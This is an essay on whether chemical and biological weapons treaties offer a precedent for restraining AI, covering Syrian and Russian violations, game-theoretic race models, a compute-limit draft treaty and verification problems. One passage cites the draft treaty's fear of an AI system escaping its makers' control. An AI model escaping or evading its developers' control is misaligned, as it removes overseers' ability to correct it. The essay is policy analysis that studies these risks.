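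OPCW officials suspected for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but they could not find what was missing until rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and a new government began to cooperate. In May 2026, inspectors found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). By September, Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, which Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) calls the first such effort since 2014.

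Inspections thus got rid of a large arsenal but missed part of it for more than a decade, in a country under close international scrutiny. The OPCW's members did at least have ways to respond that the BWC lacks. In 2017, Russia used its Security Council veto to end a joint UN-OPCW investigation into who had carried out the Syrian attacks. The OPCW's members then voted to set up their own investigation team, which no single state could block. They also suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 and restored them in July 2026, as Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports.

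Russia's breaches are smaller in scale but harder to deal with, because Russia is a great power. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence for poisoning Sergei Skripal, a former spy, with a Novichok nerve agent in 2018, months after the OPCW had confirmed that Russia's declared stockpile was destroyed. Two years later, German doctors treated the opposition leader Alexei Navalny for poisoning with a similar agent. Russia denies responsibility for both poisonings. Inspections designed to find arsenals are unlikely to detect the tiny amounts used in these cases.

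American officials also accuse Russia of repeatedly using riot control agents such as tear gas "as a method of warfare" in Ukraine, the Arms Control Association reports. The CWC allows police to use these agents but bans soldiers from fighting with them. This is a clear example of the general purpose criterion, under which a chemical's legality depends on the purpose it is used for.

Syria and Russia had both renounced chemical weapons, but Assad and the Russian army apparently used them anyway. Erath (2026) notes in *Time To Fund the OPCW* that chemical weapons have killed thousands of people since 1993, despite a general view that they have little military utility. Assad, like Iraq's government in the 1980s, used them on people with hardly any protection.

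### The treaties in late 2026

The CWC has 193 members, four more than the BWC. Israel has signed the CWC but not ratified it, and Egypt and North Korea have never signed. This wide membership is better evidence of a strong norm than of how much states gave up, because most members never had such weapons.

The best-known public list of suspected violators is the annual American compliance report. The April 2025 edition (U.S. State Department, 2025) has separate BWC entries on China, North Korea, Iran and Russia, but the accusations differ in strength. The report says North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). The 2021 edition had already said that Russia "maintains an offensive" programme. The Washington Times (2025) reports a more cautious concern about China,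 that its military does biological and toxin research with potential military applications.

These are one government's judgments about its rivals, and it keeps much of the evidence secret. They may also miss programmes, since the same intelligence services underestimated the Soviet one tenfold. A short list of suspects is therefore only moderate evidence that the other members are complying, though most have no obvious reason to cheat.

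The CWC's inspectors have lost US funding. In October 2026, Koblentz warned that the United States had stopped paying for work to find and destroy chemical weapons, just as the work in Syria was making progress.

BWC members have spent four years negotiating ways to strengthen their treaty, including compliance and verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that members made progress at the August session on a mechanism for reviewing new science but remained deeply divided over controls on transfers of materials and technology. After that session, they had five days of negotiation left to finish their recommendations for a conference in 2027.

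In September 2025, US President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to verify the BWC with AI. Giordano thought the idea promising but warned that violators could adapt the same algorithms to evade detection. The effort had produced no working system by December 2026, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the negotiators that the treaty provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

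## What the caveat implies for AI

If Grace's caveat is right, states gave up these weapons because they had little use for them. Devereaux concludes from this, in his ACOUP essay, that "the only way you ban weapons is after they are basically useless anyway". He adds that the great powers' judgment is the one that matters, and that they may then enforce the ban on smaller states. He would expect chemical warfare to return if someone developed a gas that could defeat masks and suits. On this view, governments will give up only what they don't need, so they won't give up AI.

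The cases of biological and chemical weapons can't establish that a weapon must be useless before it can be banned. Useless weapons would be banned first even if uselessness only made a ban easier. Distinguishing the two possibilities requires evidence from weapons that armies still want.

### Weapons that armies still want

Devereaux's own comparisons are land mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. One treaty bans anti-personnel mines and another bans cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs that can lie unexploded for years. When he wrote in 2020, the United States, Russia, China, India, Iran, Israel, Pakistan and both Koreas were outside the mine treaty, and most of the largest military powers were outside the cluster munitions treaty. He thinks signing is easy for countries that don't expect to fight or can rely on an ally's weapons. Later events have mostly supported him.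 In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty.

Britain and France fit his account less well, since both have strong armies and joined both treaties. But their ally the United States kept its cluster munitions, so they gave up less than it appears.

None of the great powers has given up nuclear weapons, but they have accepted limits on them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) collects such cases as precedents for a treaty on AI. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and a 1991 treaty required each side to phase out more than four thousand warheads. The Non-Proliferation Treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states down, although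 India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left. As early as 1922, the main naval powers agreed to scrap dozens of their largest warships.

Devereaux's claim therefore holds up fairly well for abolition by great powers, but it fails for restraint in general. Slowing AI would be more like capping warheads than abolishing poison gas.

Usefulness is also only one factor. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue that arms control depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horribleness, and on whether an agreement is politically feasible. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, they write that the contrast between nuclear and chemical weapons best illustrates the first condition. A useful weapon can still be a candidate for control if people find it horrible enough.

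### How useful is AI?

Grace's caveat does not apply to today's AI. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Anthropic still made an operating loss, so AI's value to its makers is less certain than its value to its customers.

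Armed forces want AI too. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) describes a dispute that began when Anthropic sought assurances that its model Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon was ready to fall out with a leading AI company rather than accept limits on how it used the company's model, whereas the American Joint Chiefs defended germ weapons only half-heartedly in 1969.

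Grace can accept all of this and still count an AI likely to destroy its maker among her worthless technologies, however much money its harmless predecessors earn. That argument is sound if the danger is close to certain. Most people who worry about AI think it is well short of certain, so the question is how great the danger must be to outweigh the potential gains.

### A race with a variable prize

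Grace explores this with a game she calls the "safety-or-suicide race". Two players each decide whether to build a dangerous AI, and a player who builds loses 1. If either builds, everyone loses 10 with probability p. If the world survives, a sole builder takes 10 from the other player, while two builders take nothing from each other. Grace sets p at one half and finds that each player should do whatever the other does.

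The argument over the caveat is about the size of the prize, so we can treat the prize as a variable, V, and keep the rival's loss at 10. If the rival abstains, a player gets 0 by abstaining too and an average of −1 − 10p + (1 − p)V by building. Building is therefore better only when p is below (V − 1)/(V + 10).

If the rival builds, a player who abstains loses 10 for certain, either in the catastrophe or to the winner. A player who also builds loses 1 + 10p, which is less than 10 whenever p is below 0.9, whatever the prize.

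| Prize for a sole builder (V) | If the rival abstains, build when p is below | If the rival builds, build when p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A prize of 1 only covers the cost of building, so neither player has a reason to start. This is a simple version of Grace's caveat. But a player who believes the rival has already started should usually build too, and Soviet officials who thought the American germ programme had never stopped were in roughly that position. With a prize of 10, each player should copy the other at any risk from 0.45 to 0.9. With a prize of 100, that range is gone, and a player should build at any risk below 0.9 whatever the rival does.

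These numbers are illustrative. Grace made hers up and points out that human extinction is not really ten times as bad as the cost of some research. If the catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 instead of 10 and the prize stays at 10, a player whose rival abstains should build only when p is below about 0.08. The threshold for a player whose rival is building stays at 0.9, because that player faces the catastrophe either way. In this game, a worse catastrophe therefore gives players more reason not to start a race, but no more reason to leave one.

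Decisions to build depend on the value of p that decision-makers believe. Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity. In the game with a prize of 10 and a loss of 10, a player who believes this should build regardless of what the other does, though both would be better off if neither built. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the usual solution is an agreement that each side can check. With the larger loss of 100, the threshold falls within that 5–10% range, so small differences of opinion decide whether anyone starts building.

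The game also leaves out safety work, which can protect a rival as well. In one of Grace's more complicated models, AI built without safety work has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival is putting all its effort into speed. The other side's best response is still to put all its effort into safety, because half the benefit reaches the rival, who will probably win. Grace doubts that these models are very good, but they suggest that a low p does not necessarily make racing the best choice.

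Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, reaches a similar view in a 2026 essay on restraint. He gives an example in which the risk of extinction is 50% if your side builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other side does, and 10% if neither rushes. Each side then has reason to rush if the other is rushing and to wait if the other is waiting. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. It is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma because neither side gains by rushing while the other waits.

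But Carlsmith also sees that this hope could fail, because a government that doesn't believe in the danger will rush regardless of what its rivals do and won't want an agreement. Grace's reply to her own caveat therefore has to be both correct and convincing to the people in charge.

### What would a ban cover?

The weapons treaties banned weapons such as plague bombs but left peaceful biology and chemistry, including vaccine work, lawful. The closer parallel in AI is therefore a ban on certain systems that leaves the rest alone. The most detailed proposal of this kind is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would ban training new models with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep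 using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

This limit would require a far smaller sacrifice than giving up AI, but a far larger one than Nixon's renunciation did. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times the computing that the limit permits. The limit would stop companies from training successors to the products that now bring in their revenue.

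The draft also can't rely on a general purpose criterion like the one in the weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues fear a system that escapes its makers' control, and good intentions wouldn't prevent that. They limit the amount of computing instead, which is a crude proxy for danger. By the estimate they use, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. After two years, a run at the legal limit could produce a system as capable as one that would have needed nine times as much computing at the start.

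For this reason, the draft restricts both large training runs and research on AI algorithms. An AI treaty along these lines would need the kind of research ban that negotiators removed from the BWC.

### Could anyone check it?

In *Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 study of arms control across 24 weapon technologies, Vaynman and Volpe argue that whether states can police such a line depends on how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how far it has spread through the armed forces and the economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to see a great deal, and if the technology is also widespread, they will learn secrets unrelated to the treaty. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for agreements.

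Anti-satellite weapons are the main example. Three rounds of talks on them failed. In the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American space shuttle as a weapon, because a craft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one. The Americans couldn't find a way to prove that the shuttle wouldn't be used for sabotage, and by the 1980s they also feared what inspections would reveal about their other satellites.

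Modern biotechnology is also in the dead zone. The BWC is the only agreement Vaynman and Volpe found there, and it has no verification. Chemical and nuclear weapons are outside the dead zone because armed forces use them for narrow purposes, so inspectors learn little about anything else. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone and call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable".

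If this is right, the CWC is the most needed precedent for AI but also the hardest to follow. An agreement on AI would resemble the one on biological weapons, where the United States could accept a promise that nobody checked. A government that expects AI to decide wars could hardly be as relaxed about a rival's cheating.

Their forecast may be too pessimistic for limits on training, however. Vaynman and Volpe have in mind military uses of AI, which look like civilian ones because the difference lies in the code. Large training runs, by contrast, take place in data centres, which *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) places somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. These data centres need thousands of specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, along with a great deal of power and cooling, so inspectors have physical things to count.

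The same data centre may also serve commercial products and intelligence agencies. Records that reveal an illegal run could also show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power. Daley thinks better analysis makes this problem worse, because it helps an inspector spy as well as detect cheating. The inspected side then restricts access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance and leads the other side to demand more access.

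He is also considering a more modest agreement than a ban, in which China and the United States would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Even that would become less useful as models gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer a question, because there would be no new training run to declare.

How much doubt about compliance to tolerate is a political choice. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They settled on a treaty that left out underground tests, which were the ones that required inspectors. Negotiations over AI could plausibly also end in a narrower agreement. CNAS (2022) considered a ban on all military AI probably infeasible but thought that governments might prohibit or regulate particular uses.

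### Who relies on the precedent

Campaigners for limits on AI cite the weapons treaties. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, urging governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. Its organisers point to the BWC as evidence that hostile states can cooperate. The BWC is an awkward example because the Soviet Union was expanding its germ programme when it signed. The American government was unpersuaded for other reasons. In the same week as the call, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

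Scher and colleagues say precedents show that a mechanism is politically and practically feasible, but don't guarantee that it will work for AI. Their draft borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but not the rule that the accused state can't veto them. Inspections must be approved by a council that initially consists of the United States and China and acts by consensus, so as worded, either country could block an inspection of itself. The draft relies on each country's own intelligence services to make up for this.

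*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* avoids this problem. The draft, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the danger of superintelligence, cites the OPCW as a model and lets a majority of a fifteen-member council approve an inspection. This is closer to the chemical treaty, but the two countries whose consent matters most would probably be less willing to accept it.

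Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, thinks such choices hardly matter. Its essay *The future of AI is already written* (2025) argues that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilisation, and compares humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley". The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, though that doesn't make it false. If germ weapons and gas were useless, giving them up is no counterexample. Scrapping the battleships and warheads is a better one, because governments had paid heavily for them and still thought such weapons mattered.

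AI has provided one small test. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could secure their software. It cited a leap in the model's ability to hack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Customers would have paid for the model, and much of the harm from a wider release would have fallen on strangers. Anthropic's decision therefore fits AI Impacts' idea of a resisted temptation better than Nixon's does.

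The restriction lasted about two months. On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The company had delayed a release without giving up the technology, and it kept building in the meantime. That still counts as slowing down in Grace's sense, but Anthropic lost at most a couple of months of sales.
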